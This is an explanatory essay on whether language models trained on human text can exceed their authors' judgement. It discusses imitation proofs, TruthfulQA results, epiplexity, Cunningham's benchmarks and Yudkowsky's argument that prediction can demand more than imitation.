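# Does learning from human writing limit a language model's wisdom to that of its authors?

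## The argument that a model can be no wiser than its authors

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of writing, nearly all of it by people. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, whether such training could only help a model match human performance, never surpass it. Sutskever disputed that limit, but he granted that, on the surface, a program that learns to predict what people do would seem able only to copy them.

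The worry about ability in general has a narrower and in some ways harder form, which concerns judgement. We can tell that a chess program is better than every grandmaster because it beats them. Nobody has a comparable way to show that an answer about how to live, or about what a society owes future generations, improves on the answers of the wisest people who have written about it. And if a model learns everything from those people, it is natural to suppose that it can at most repeat the best of them.

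### How a language model learns from text

A language model learns from a corpus, a body of human-written text. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For example, if the corpus contains the sentence "she apologized to her brother" and the model gave "brother" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8, it would be about 0.2. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next stretch of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. To generate text, one gives the model an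 opening, called the prompt, draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

This procedure does not reward good sense as such. A foolish sentence in the corpus counts for as much as a wise one of the same length. But a model can lower its penalty by working out who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. Each type has its own beliefs, and each article has a single author. The experiment trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 short, artificially generated documents of this sort. A simple linear readout of the network's internal state then recovered the type of author, and intervening on the network made it write as an author of a chosen type would. The paper acknowledges that the data were a very crude stand-in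 for natural language, but inferring things about the writer also improves prediction in a real corpus. Halfway through an angry letter, a model will predict the rest better if its internal state registers the anger.

The simulated author is the writer whose text a model is in effect continuing, and is distinct from the model. A base model that can write like a wise person will write like a crank whenever the prompt looks like a crank wrote it.

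The assistants people use are base models with further training. Developers usually continue the predictive training on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever described the version that uses human feedback. People's judgements of the model's outputs train a reward function, which then scores new text from the model, so by 2023 most of the data at this stage came from AI. Developers have since added verifiable rewards, which come from reliable checks such as proof checkers or program tests. Either kind of reward can favour an output that no person has written. So "a program that predicts human writing" is an exact description of a base model but only a partial description of a current assistant.

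### Why the question bears on values

People building a very capable AI have to decide what it should aim at. One option is to give it a list of their own values. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, ask why anyone should assume that today's values are the right ones, given how far values have shifted even in recent history. Building them in could stall further moral progress. The alternative, called indirect normativity, is to specify a way of finding out what people would want if they reflected well.

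Its best-known version comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew what was inside. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision. He then extends the idea from missing facts to missing thought and character. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people they would like to be, to the extent that those wishes agree.

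Extrapolating a person's wishes becomes less reliable the further it goes, and Yudkowsky names three ways this happens. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, spread is how unpredictable the wish is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself. When these are large, he wants the AI to be slow to use the extrapolation as a reason to promote anything, and much readier to use it as a warning.

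A similar figure appeared earlier in moral philosophy. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth's observer differs from the better-informed Fred, but both are idealized reflectors, meaning hypothetical people who judge with full information, ample time, consistency and freedom from bias.

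Nobody can consult an idealized reflector, so anyone who wants to follow one has to estimate its verdicts. In 2004 Yudkowsky left the estimating to "something complicated" that a future AI would do with a model of the person's mind. Language models may offer an easier way. Oleg Trott, in the post *Alignment*, proposes giving a very good language model its goal in plain English: do what some named person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do". One commenter said he had reinvented a single-person version of Yudkowsky's idea. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions because they learn from human data, and thinks it plausible that they will come to mirror the judgements of reflective humans. He gives perhaps 60% odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important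 moral questions, and thinks it likely that AIs would get closer to those answers than people do even if they missed them.

People disagree about whether "the" idealized reflector is a well-defined target. Another commenter under Trott's post listed many doubts, including that the same person with different experiences would end up with different values, and that there is no canonical way to scale up a human being. A third replied that many different outcomes of good reflection might each be far better than what people have now, so it would hardly matter that there is more than one. Trott's proposal holds up even if much of this vagueness remains, and so does the objection that a model is no wiser than its authors. The objection requires only someone who is better informed, more patient and less biased than any author, and who would sometimes answer differently for that reason.

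### What counts as wisdom

In the version of their paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimization cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale, or because the choice will change what the chooser wants. The possible outcomes may be impossible to list, let alone assign probabilities to. The situation may also be far outside anyone's experience, or finding the best answer may take more computation than anyone has.

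Their examples come from everyday family and working life. Willa's children are fighting over money, and she draws on her own life to persuade them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better than she does. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what could have caused it.

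Each of them uses what the paper calls object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers and include rules of thumb such as "prioritize family relationships". Such rules conflict ("look before you leap", "he who hesitates is lost"), so a wise person also needs metacognitive strategies to manage them, such as checking whether one has the relevant facts, choosing between conflicting rules, and noticing when a rule has given an absurd result. Willa, for example, would drop her usual advice if one of her children were exploiting the other. Johnson and colleagues think that current AI is weakest at using these metacognitive strategies.

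Their definition covers some problems that events eventually settle. Ron's candidate, for example, will win or lose. A language model's claim to wisdom is harder to defend on problems that events never settle, so it helps to define wisdom more narrowly, as good judgement about what matters and what to do where no agreed test settles the answer.

Johnson and colleagues also reject the idea that only a rare elite is wise. Most people are wise at some times and foolish at others. This makes "the wisest author" in a corpus less well defined than it sounds, because someone who writes sensibly about grief may write foolishly about money.

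A model might answer wisely without being wise. Ordinary training scores outputs, not the reasoning behind them, so Johnson and colleagues expect it to produce a system that often emulates a wise human's decisions without being metacognitively wise itself. This is a serious concern for an AI that will act on its own in unfamiliar situations, where emulation without metacognitive wisdom may fail. It matters less to someone who wants an estimate of what an idealized reflector would say, because an accurate estimate is useful however the model arrives at it. The argument is therefore best stated in terms of the model's answers.

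### The argument in numbered steps

The limit argument, as it may be called, runs as follows.

1. Training makes the model match human writing.
2. A model that matches human writing answers, at best, as its wisest author would.
3. No author is an idealized reflector.
4. So the model cannot answer as an idealized reflector would.

This is a reconstruction, since there seems to be no standard statement of the argument about wisdom. Even the general version turns up mostly in casual talk and in the writing of people who reject it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a blog post, reports that it came up at a housewarming party. In the post's version, which is about knowledge and skill, a model could predict internet text well enough by modelling the people who wrote it. Those people do not know the genome of the next pandemic virus, so the model does not need to know it either. The post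 argues that this reasoning is mistaken.

The closest remark about wisdom itself comes from Chris Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*. Leong favours training models to imitate particular people whom the developers consider wise, and he says the method's power "depends hugely on who you are able to train on". This is premise 2 applied to a hand-picked corpus. He does not treat this dependence as final, since he also lists ways of amplifying the imitations, such as having them debate one another.

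A commenter on Trott's post comes closest to applying the limit argument to idealized reflection. The commenter says that a base model given Trott's instruction will produce whatever text would be likely to follow it on the internet, rather than do what the person would have wanted after careful thought. The commenter compares this to asking for the blueprints of a fusion power plant. Nobody knows how to build one that works, so any blueprints online are fictional or wrong, and a better predictor will be better at producing fictional or wrong blueprints. A working design would be a prediction error. The commenter grants that the model has absorbed everything its authors know, so the objection does not depend on the model being ignorant. If the blueprints are replaced with the considered advice of an idealized reflector, the result is very nearly the limit argument, applied to base models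 that people steer by prompting alone.

Premises 2 and 3 need to be more precise before anyone can assess them. Premise 2 could mean that, across all questions taken together, the model does no better than its single wisest author. A model that answers family questions as Willa would and cardiac questions as Daphne would is a counterexample, because it is wiser overall than either woman. Premise 2 could instead mean that on each question the model never improves on the best answer some author would give. The same model is no counterexample to that claim. But this second reading requires a stronger premise 3, because a person who falls far short of the ideal can still be right about a particular question, as Fred might have been by guessing box B. The argument then needs every author to fall short of the idealized reflector on some of the same important questions. That is plausible, given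 how often whole societies have changed their minds, but it is a much stronger claim than that nobody is perfect.

Few people would deny premise 3 in its ordinary sense. The replies go for the other two, mostly for premise 2:

- Predicting writers well takes a model of the world that they write about, and not only of the writers, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues. This denies premise 2.
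- A prompt can call for a speaker wiser than any author, which was Sutskever's answer to Patel. This denies premise 2.
- Authors make different mistakes, and averaging over many authors cancels some of them. This denies premise 2.
- A model can follow the best-informed author on each question, or join up facts that no single author had together. The former denies premise 2 only as a claim about the whole record; the latter denies it for single questions too.
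- A model can reason at greater length than any author did. This denies premise 2.
- Reinforcement learning can favour answers that nobody wrote. This denies premise 1.

Commenters under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* briefly raise several of these. One commenter also replies to the last that if the reward comes from human feedback, the intelligence of that feedback limits how far the model can improve. This reply repeats premise 2, but applies it to the people who rate the answers instead of the people who wrote the corpus.

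## What exact imitation can and cannot achieve

Premise 2 of the limit argument is that a model matching human writing answers, at best, as its wisest author would. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for one kind of model. A model that copies its authors perfectly, and does nothing else, never scores higher on average than the best of them. Most of the paper is about how models can exceed this limit, but the proof is still the best support for the limit argument, and its assumptions show where the limit might not hold.

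### Why a perfect copy never beats the best author

Zhang and colleagues call the authors experts. Suppose there are k of them. Faced with question x, expert i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). Each training example comes from drawing a question, picking one of the experts at random with equal chances, and recording that expert's answer. The recorded answers to x therefore follow the mixture, which is the average of the experts' distributions:

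m(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

A reward r(x, y) measures how good answer y is to question x, and an expert's score is their expected reward, averaged over the test questions. The model's score is defined the same way, but its training doesn't use the reward. Training only minimizes cross-entropy, the average of the logarithmic penalty described earlier. If the model gives answer y the probability f(y|x), its cross-entropy on question x is the sum, over all answers, of −m(y|x) ln f(y|x).

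The proof then takes three steps.

1. The best predictor is the mixture. Cross-entropy splits into two parts. One is the sum of −m ln m, which depends only on the authors, so the model cannot change it. The other is the sum of m ln(m/f), which is zero when f equals m and positive otherwise. A learner with unlimited data, free to choose any function, therefore ends up with f = m on every question.
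2. Expected reward is linear in the mixture. The model's expected reward on x is the sum of r(x, y) m(y|x) over all answers. Because m is the average of the experts' distributions, this sum is the average of the experts' expected rewards. The same holds after averaging over the test questions, so the model's score is the average of the experts' scores.
3. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So at least one expert scores as high as the model, or higher.

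For example, suppose three authors answer yes-or-no questions and are right with probability 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each supplies a third of the training answers, so the proportion of right answers is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.7. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. If it copied the best author's 0.8 instead, the penalty would rise to about 0.64, so training moves the model towards 0.7. At temperature 1, the sampling setting at which the model draws answers at their learned probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, which is better than the weakest author, equal to the middle one and worse than the best.

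A perfect copy is only as good as its average author, so it matches the best author only when all the authors are equally good. The limit proposed in the limit argument is therefore, if anything, too high for a perfect copy.

The proof covers wisdom as well as chess, because the reward can be anything that ranks some answers above others, even if nobody can measure it. If the reward is 1 for the answer an idealized reflector would give and 0 for any other, then a perfect copy agrees with the reflector no more often than the author who agrees with it most.

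The result also holds when the test is a single question, so it supports the stricter reading of premise 2, that the model never improves on the best answer any author would give. A perfect copy cannot produce a new answer at all, because an answer that no author would ever give has zero probability in the mixture.

### What the proof assumes

The earlier counterexample was a model that answers family questions as Willa would and cardiac questions as Daphne would. The proof rules this model out by assuming that both women answer both kinds of question equally often. A perfect copy would then answer half of the cardiac questions as Willa would. This is one of four assumptions that matter here:

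- **Every author answers every question equally often.** In a real corpus, cardiologists write much of what there is to read about hearts. Zhang and colleagues note that a model might beat its best author if the weights were unequal, and they leave the analysis to future work.
- **Training covers every question in the test.** The test may ask some questions more often than the training data did, but it may not ask anything new. On a question that no author has answered there is nothing to copy, and the model's answer depends on how it generalizes. Zhang and colleagues say that extending their results to reasoning would mean giving up this assumption.
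- **The model samples at temperature 1.** At a temperature near 0 it gives its most probable answer every time, which is how some of the chess models in the same paper came to outplay everyone in their training data.
- **Nothing follows imitation.** The proof leaves out reinforcement learning and every other kind of further training.

Most replies to premise 2 drop one of these assumptions. Averaging over authors requires a lower temperature, and following the best-informed author requires unequal authorship. Joining up scattered facts, reasoning at length and writing as an imaginary wiser speaker all involve text that training did not cover. Reinforcement learning drops the last assumption.

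Another reply is that prediction requires a model of the world. This describes the abilities a model needs to match the mixture, but the proof is only about how good its answers are once it has matched it. A perfect copy might have much ability that its answers never show. That ability can improve the answers only if one of the four assumptions does not hold.

### Models that copied common falsehoods

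The language models of 2021 were much closer to pure imitators than current assistants are. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether such models repeat common human mistakes. The researchers wrote 817 questions on health, law, superstitions and other subjects that some people would answer falsely. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the text the model learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

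With a standard prompt, that model was truthful on about 20% of the questions. The same version of GPT-3 achieved the best result of any model, 58%, when its prompt told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. That reply counted as truthful, so the 58% overstates how well the model did. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a person with internet access, 94% of answers were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative.

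Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues think the larger models had learned the training text better, including its falsehoods. But the choice of questions might also explain the result. For part of the test, the researchers had tried out questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. The 437 questions that remained might have exploited some quirk of large models that has nothing to do with imitation.

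To check, they changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a myth. For example, GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was about mops, it answered cleaning floors. On the altered questions, larger models were more truthful in every model family. This supports imitation as the explanation, although the scores don't measure how often the models erred on ordinary questions, because the questions had been filtered.

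The main results came from temperature 0, so random sampling did not cause the falsehoods. If most people who write about broken mirrors repeat the superstition, the superstition is the most probable answer, and lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it more often. Larger models did worse than smaller ones at temperature 1 too.

Lin and colleagues expected further training to help more than greater size, and results from newer models soon partly supported this. Outside groups tested InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on people's preferences between answers, and WebGPT, which could search the web. Both did better than the original GPT-3, and size began to help again among the largest of the newer models, but all of them still did much worse than the person.

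The original authors have since revised the test. The new version, used in *DISCO* (2025), has 791 questions, drops outdated items and adds a choice between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. The revision may not fix another weakness. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged, and the false ones short and confident. A simple classifier that used this difference scored 0.73 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) is an attempt to remove such cues from truthfulness tests.

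Researchers still use TruthfulQA to look for copied misconceptions, as in *CHORD* (2026). But the 2021 scores reflect how imitation affected the models of that time, so they are poor evidence about assistants that have since had a great deal of other training.

### Whether a model can hold more than its data

Dropping the proof's assumptions would achieve little if a more general limit applied regardless of the temperature or who wrote what. Information theory seems to provide such a limit. Let W be what we want to know, X the corpus, and Y anything a computer makes from the corpus, such as a trained model. By the data processing inequality, I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the corpus therefore cannot add information about W. This may seem to imply that a model trained on human writing can contain no wisdom beyond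 what people have already put into that writing.

Even taken at face value, this inequality is weaker than the limit argument, because it compares the model with the whole corpus rather than with any one author. A model could be far wiser than every author and still satisfy it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a deeper objection. The inequality is true, but under it, everything that follows from the data counts as already known, however much computation it would take to work out. By this measure, a mathematician who proves a theorem from known axioms has added no information. Neither did AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess and the training procedure are both short, and in principle they determine everything it learned, but nobody could have worked out its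 openings just by reading the rules.

Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure for learners with limited computation. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed time. Each program's total is its own length in bits plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The length of the program with the smallest total is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that such a learner can find in the data. The rest of that total is the part that looks random to the learner.

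Unlike ordinary information, epiplexity can grow through computation alone. Finzi and colleagues show this with cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells. At each step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computation, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple, so how much a learner can learn from computed data depends heavily on which computation produced it.

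I think this reply shows that the information argument does not establish a general limit on wisdom. Two principles that a writer holds may conflict in a case the writer never considered. Whether they conflict already follows from the text, but someone has to work it out, and a model might be the first to do so. The argument still holds for missing facts. If a good decision about a new drug depends on a side effect that nobody has recorded, and nothing in the corpus bears on it, no amount of computation will reveal it.

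The same paper also addresses the first step of Zhang's proof, that the best predictor matches its source. Finzi and colleagues note that this could reasonably lead people to believe that models trained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence. In one of their experiments, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the chances that each symbol would follow each other one. The model was given the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. The program only had to look up the full table, but the model had to estimate the missing entries from the symbols so far. Its final penalty was as low as theory allows for a model that estimates them this way, so it had learned a strategy that its source never used.

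But that model had learned only to match its source. Its predictions were as good as they could be, and text drawn from them would have been no better than the original sequences. So the experiment shows that an imitator may need abilities its source lacks, but it doesn't contradict Zhang's conclusion about the quality of the imitator's answers. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, which may or may not be useful for a given task. A model could learn an enormous amount from human writing, with little of it relevant to how to live.

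### Four ways to beat the authors

Whether a model has surpassed its authors depends on the benchmark. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four benchmarks and states each in terms of squared error, which is the square of the gap between an answer and the truth.

Suppose three people estimate the heights of two buildings. Ann is exactly right about the first and 6 metres too high on the second. Ben is 3 metres too high on the first and 3 metres too low on the second. Cara is 3 metres too high on the first and exactly right about the second. Their average squared errors are 18, 9 and 4.5.

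| Cunningham's benchmark | The model's error must be no larger than | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's errors | 10.5 |
| Medium | the error of their averaged answer | 2.5 |
| Strong | the error of the best person overall | 4.5 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | 0 |

Either the medium or the strong benchmark can be the harder one to beat. Here the averaged answer is closer than the best individual guess, Cara's, because the three people's mistakes partly cancel. If they had all guessed too high, by 1, 3 and 5 metres, the average would have been off by 3 metres and the best guess by only 1.

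A perfect copy at temperature 1 picks one of the three people's answers at random, so its expected error is 10.5. It just meets the weak benchmark and fails the rest. Cunningham reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Zhang's proof, mainly because he lets the computer report an average and lets people write about what they know. When neither condition holds, his model gives much the same result as the proof. If a computer learns from one person who writes down everything she has observed, and it starts from the same assumptions as she does, it gives all the same answers she would, including her mistakes. If she writes down only some of her observations, it generally does worse than she does on everything else.

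Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily pass the first three benchmarks by reducing noise and combining expertise. The super-strong benchmark requires more than that. The model might combine information that no single person had in full, start from better assumptions and so notice a pattern that everyone missed, or use tacit knowledge, which people rely on in their judgments but cannot put into words.

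An idealized reflector would pass all four benchmarks. A model standing in for one has to pass the super-strong benchmark, at least on the important questions that every author gets wrong. Passing the other three is not enough, because a model can do that by picking or blending answers people have already given.

The super-strong benchmark is odd in one respect, though, because it gives people credit for luck. If writers have argued for both sides of a yes-or-no question, some of them are right, and the model can at best tie with them. The best person also differs from question to question, and nobody knows in advance who it will be. A model that passes the strong benchmark should satisfy someone who just wants better advice than any one person could give.

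Cunningham adds that on some tasks human judgement defines the right answer, so no model could pass the super-strong benchmark even in principle. In content moderation, for example, the right answer is usually whatever most of the paid raters say, or what a senior employee decides on reflection. If wisdom were whatever the wisest people have said, the limit argument would be true by definition. But if wisdom is what an idealized reflector would conclude, it may differ from everything on record. This leaves room for a model to do better than its authors, but nobody can look up the right answers and calculate its error.

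## Why predicting people can take more ability than being one of them

The proof by Zhang and colleagues puts no limit on how much ability it takes to become a perfect copy. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that, contrary to what many people assume, a program can need more than a person's own abilities to predict what that person will write, because some text is much easier to write than to predict.

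### Text that is easier to write than to predict

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To add a row, the writer picks two primes, say 211 and 307, multiplies them, and writes "64,777, 211, 307". The multiplication takes a minute with pencil and paper. A model that reads the row from left to right gets 64,777 first and has to find its factors to predict what comes next. If, for simplicity, each number is one token, a model that cannot factor and spreads its probability evenly over the 143 three-digit primes gets a penalty of −ln(1/143), or about 5, for 211. A model that can factor, and has learned that the writer puts the smaller prime first, gets a penalty close to zero. Training therefore rewards the model for being able to factor, an ability the writer never used.

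A computer can instantly multiply primes that are hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage this, but he uses the example to show that a predictor may need to be more capable than the person it predicts. He makes the same point with a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short string computed from a text in a way that is practically impossible to reverse. The writer can compute each hash from its text, but a model sees the hash first and has to predict the text from it.

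Ordinary writing is also often harder to predict than to write, because writers know things that a reader learns only further down the page. Scientists run an experiment before they write the results section, and journalists report what has already happened. To predict those sentences, a model would have to infer how the experiment turned out or what happened that day, which perhaps no human could do. Writers also have more time. Someone can spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, but a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of computing steps.

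Even a dull prediction can require methods that no writer used. In text with lines of a fixed width, the line break is a token, so the model has to predict when each line will end, whereas a typist just sees the edge of the page. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes researchers' finding that a model does this by representing the relevant quantities as helices in a six-dimensional space and rotating them in a way that amounts to comparing or multiplying numbers.

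### Predicting Tycho Brahe's journal

The most useful example for judging the limit argument comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, they imagine an AI trained on texts written up to 1601 that has never heard of the astronomer Tycho Brahe but has to predict each entry in his journal. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards, and an AI that could work out when this would happen would predict the journal better. Training would therefore strengthen whatever parts of the AI were good at working out how planets move. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion. Johannes Kepler later used his data to show that the planets follow ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses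 by gravity.

The example is compatible with Zhang's proof. Brahe looked at the sky and then wrote down what he saw, so a perfect copy of him would write entries as accurate as his, errors included. But the AI has to produce the entry without seeing the sky. If it can write next year's entries today, it can do something Brahe could not, even though its entries are no more accurate than the ones he wrote after looking. So if an author wrote with hindsight, an exact imitator can be wiser than the author was beforehand.

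Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a point of principle. In a supplementary answer drafted in early 2025, they grant that language models at the time did not seem to be "quite there yet". A later note says that AIs had since begun to do novel mathematical work and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways, though they did not yet match the best people at the most visionary research. By then, leading models had also been trained extensively in ways other than prediction, so their mathematical work is weak evidence of what prediction alone can achieve.

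### Whether the task is harder than being human

In the most substantial reply beneath Yudkowsky's essay, the commenter, apparently the researcher Jan Kulveit, agrees that human ability is not the limit for predicting internet text, but disputes the essay's further claim that the task is harder than "being an actual human". Yudkowsky calls that claim a "naked mathematical truth".

According to the reply, human brains have an equally open-ended prediction task, because one thing they do is predict sensory input. A friend of the reply's author helped analyse the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, and needed a model of what a complicated set of detectors would show after an enormous number of particle collisions. Predicting everything a person might ever see would mean understanding nearly everything in the observable universe, which is no easier than predicting the internet. Kulveit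 takes a similar view of language models in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, concluding that they largely fit active inference, a theory from neuroscience, but lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results.

On this view, the difficulty of a task is very little guide to how capable a system will become by attempting it. Trying to predict winning lottery numbers doesn't make people clairvoyant. Another commenter imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no special skill. A system's capability depends on how much it manages to learn with its particular design and limited computation.

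Yudkowsky answered that he had been responding to people who think that training on human text can never make an AI smarter than the humans who wrote it. He needed to show only that being human is not enough to do the model's task perfectly. The reply's author agreed with this but still rejected some of the reasoning. A later reviewer complained that the essay's examples don't fully support its title and ending, and added that the question was "academic in 2024", since developers no longer relied on predicting human text alone. Another commenter defended the essay on the narrower grounds that training still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability.

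A critic of the limit argument can take only that narrower claim from Yudkowsky's examples, and it seems correct. We can infer from it which way training pushes a model, but not how far the model will get.

A commenter on the hash example expects a trained model to fail when asked to write new rows for the list. A person would choose some text, compute its hash, and write both down. The model would write a random string that looks like a hash, followed by unrelated text. With large primes, it would similarly write a long number and then two primes that do not multiply to it. The model would do worse than the person at a task the person finds easy, because it has to begin with the part that the person worked out last. So even though prediction is harder than writing, a model trained to predict people will not necessarily write better than they do.

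### What models trained on orbits learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment much like the Brahe example. They simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws and trained a model on 10 million sequences of positions. The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, though far smaller than the leading ones. On solar systems it had never seen, it predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

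They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the model further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the right answer for 1% of the observations. A model that had learned the law should have been able to fill in the rest, but its answers were poor.

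Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in a much larger set of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. When they replaced the model with one that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their transformer relied on separate rules of thumb, each good for a particular task.

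They found something similar in Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on a grid. Models trained on records of games proposed a legal move about 90% of the time. The researchers then trained one of these models to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. It often got the board wrong, but in a way that left the same moves legal. It seemed to have learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

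*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the orbit model's failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. When training began, the model treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and by the end it had learned only a rough map of space. Without an accurate map, it could not reliably work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models plain numbers, and added a little noise during training so that the models would learn to recover from small errors.

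This worked much better, but what the models learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A model given 100 represented the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the force on the planet only roughly. For a model given just the last two, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. To get a model that represented the force accurately, the researchers had to withhold information that would have improved its predictions.

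The experiments undermine the idea that a model which predicts something very well must have found the principle behind it. A model might likewise predict people's moral judgements very accurately, case by case, without having found any principle it could apply to a new kind of case. These were small models that had seen only orbits, so the results do not show how a model that has read physics textbooks represents gravity. They also do not refute the Brahe example, because a model that had learned the ellipses from Brahe's journal would have outdone Brahe, who never discovered them.

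### A better predictor still writes the author's mistakes

Suppose training did produce a predictor with better judgement than any author. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. When she plays that person, she makes the same mistakes, although she would not make them herself. He uses this comparison to show that the predictor need not share its authors' limits. But anyone who asks the actress for advice while she is in character will get the character's advice.

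The model does the same with its simulated author. Even if it represents broken mirrors as harmless, it will predict the words "seven years of bad luck" when the likely writer is superstitious. Yudkowsky's argument therefore refutes premise 2 as a claim about the model's ability, but not as a claim about its answers.

The reply to Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt that the actress would know better. It divides a person's errors into random ones, which are practically impossible to predict, and systematic ones, which are often simplest to predict by imitating the process that produced them. A model that predicts a bigot's verdicts by reproducing the bigot's reasoning might contain no better verdict to extract.

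A corpus has many authors, though, and this may change which method is simplest. If twenty astronomers recorded Mars with twenty differently flawed instruments, the simplest way to predict all their journals would probably be to learn the motion of Mars once, then a small correction for each astronomer. Without the corrections, the model's estimate of Mars's position could be more accurate than any of the journals. This would work for twenty moralists only if their judgements also shared something better than any one moralist's view.

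Getting the better estimate out of the model is a separate problem. Cunningham suggests one way to do it, based on priors, the assumptions a learner uses to fill gaps in its data. Suppose astronomers assume that Venus will be roughly where they last saw it, while the model's priors favor cycles and it finds one that they missed. If someone asks the model outright where Venus will be on June 16, it should give the answer that the astronomers' theory predicts, because the text that follows such a question depends on what people believe. But if the prompt is an unfinished report that on June 16 Venus "was observed to be" somewhere, the model should fill in the position that its own theory predicts, because the rest of the report depends on where Venus actually was.

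Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outdone people because its priors were better. The nearest evidence he cites is a line of research, going back to the 1950s, on simple statistical formulas that weight a few measurements and add them up. These formulas made better clinical judgements than experts did. But judging from a few measurements is a much simpler problem than learning from a corpus, and the orbit experiments show that a transformer's priors can also be worse than a physicist's.

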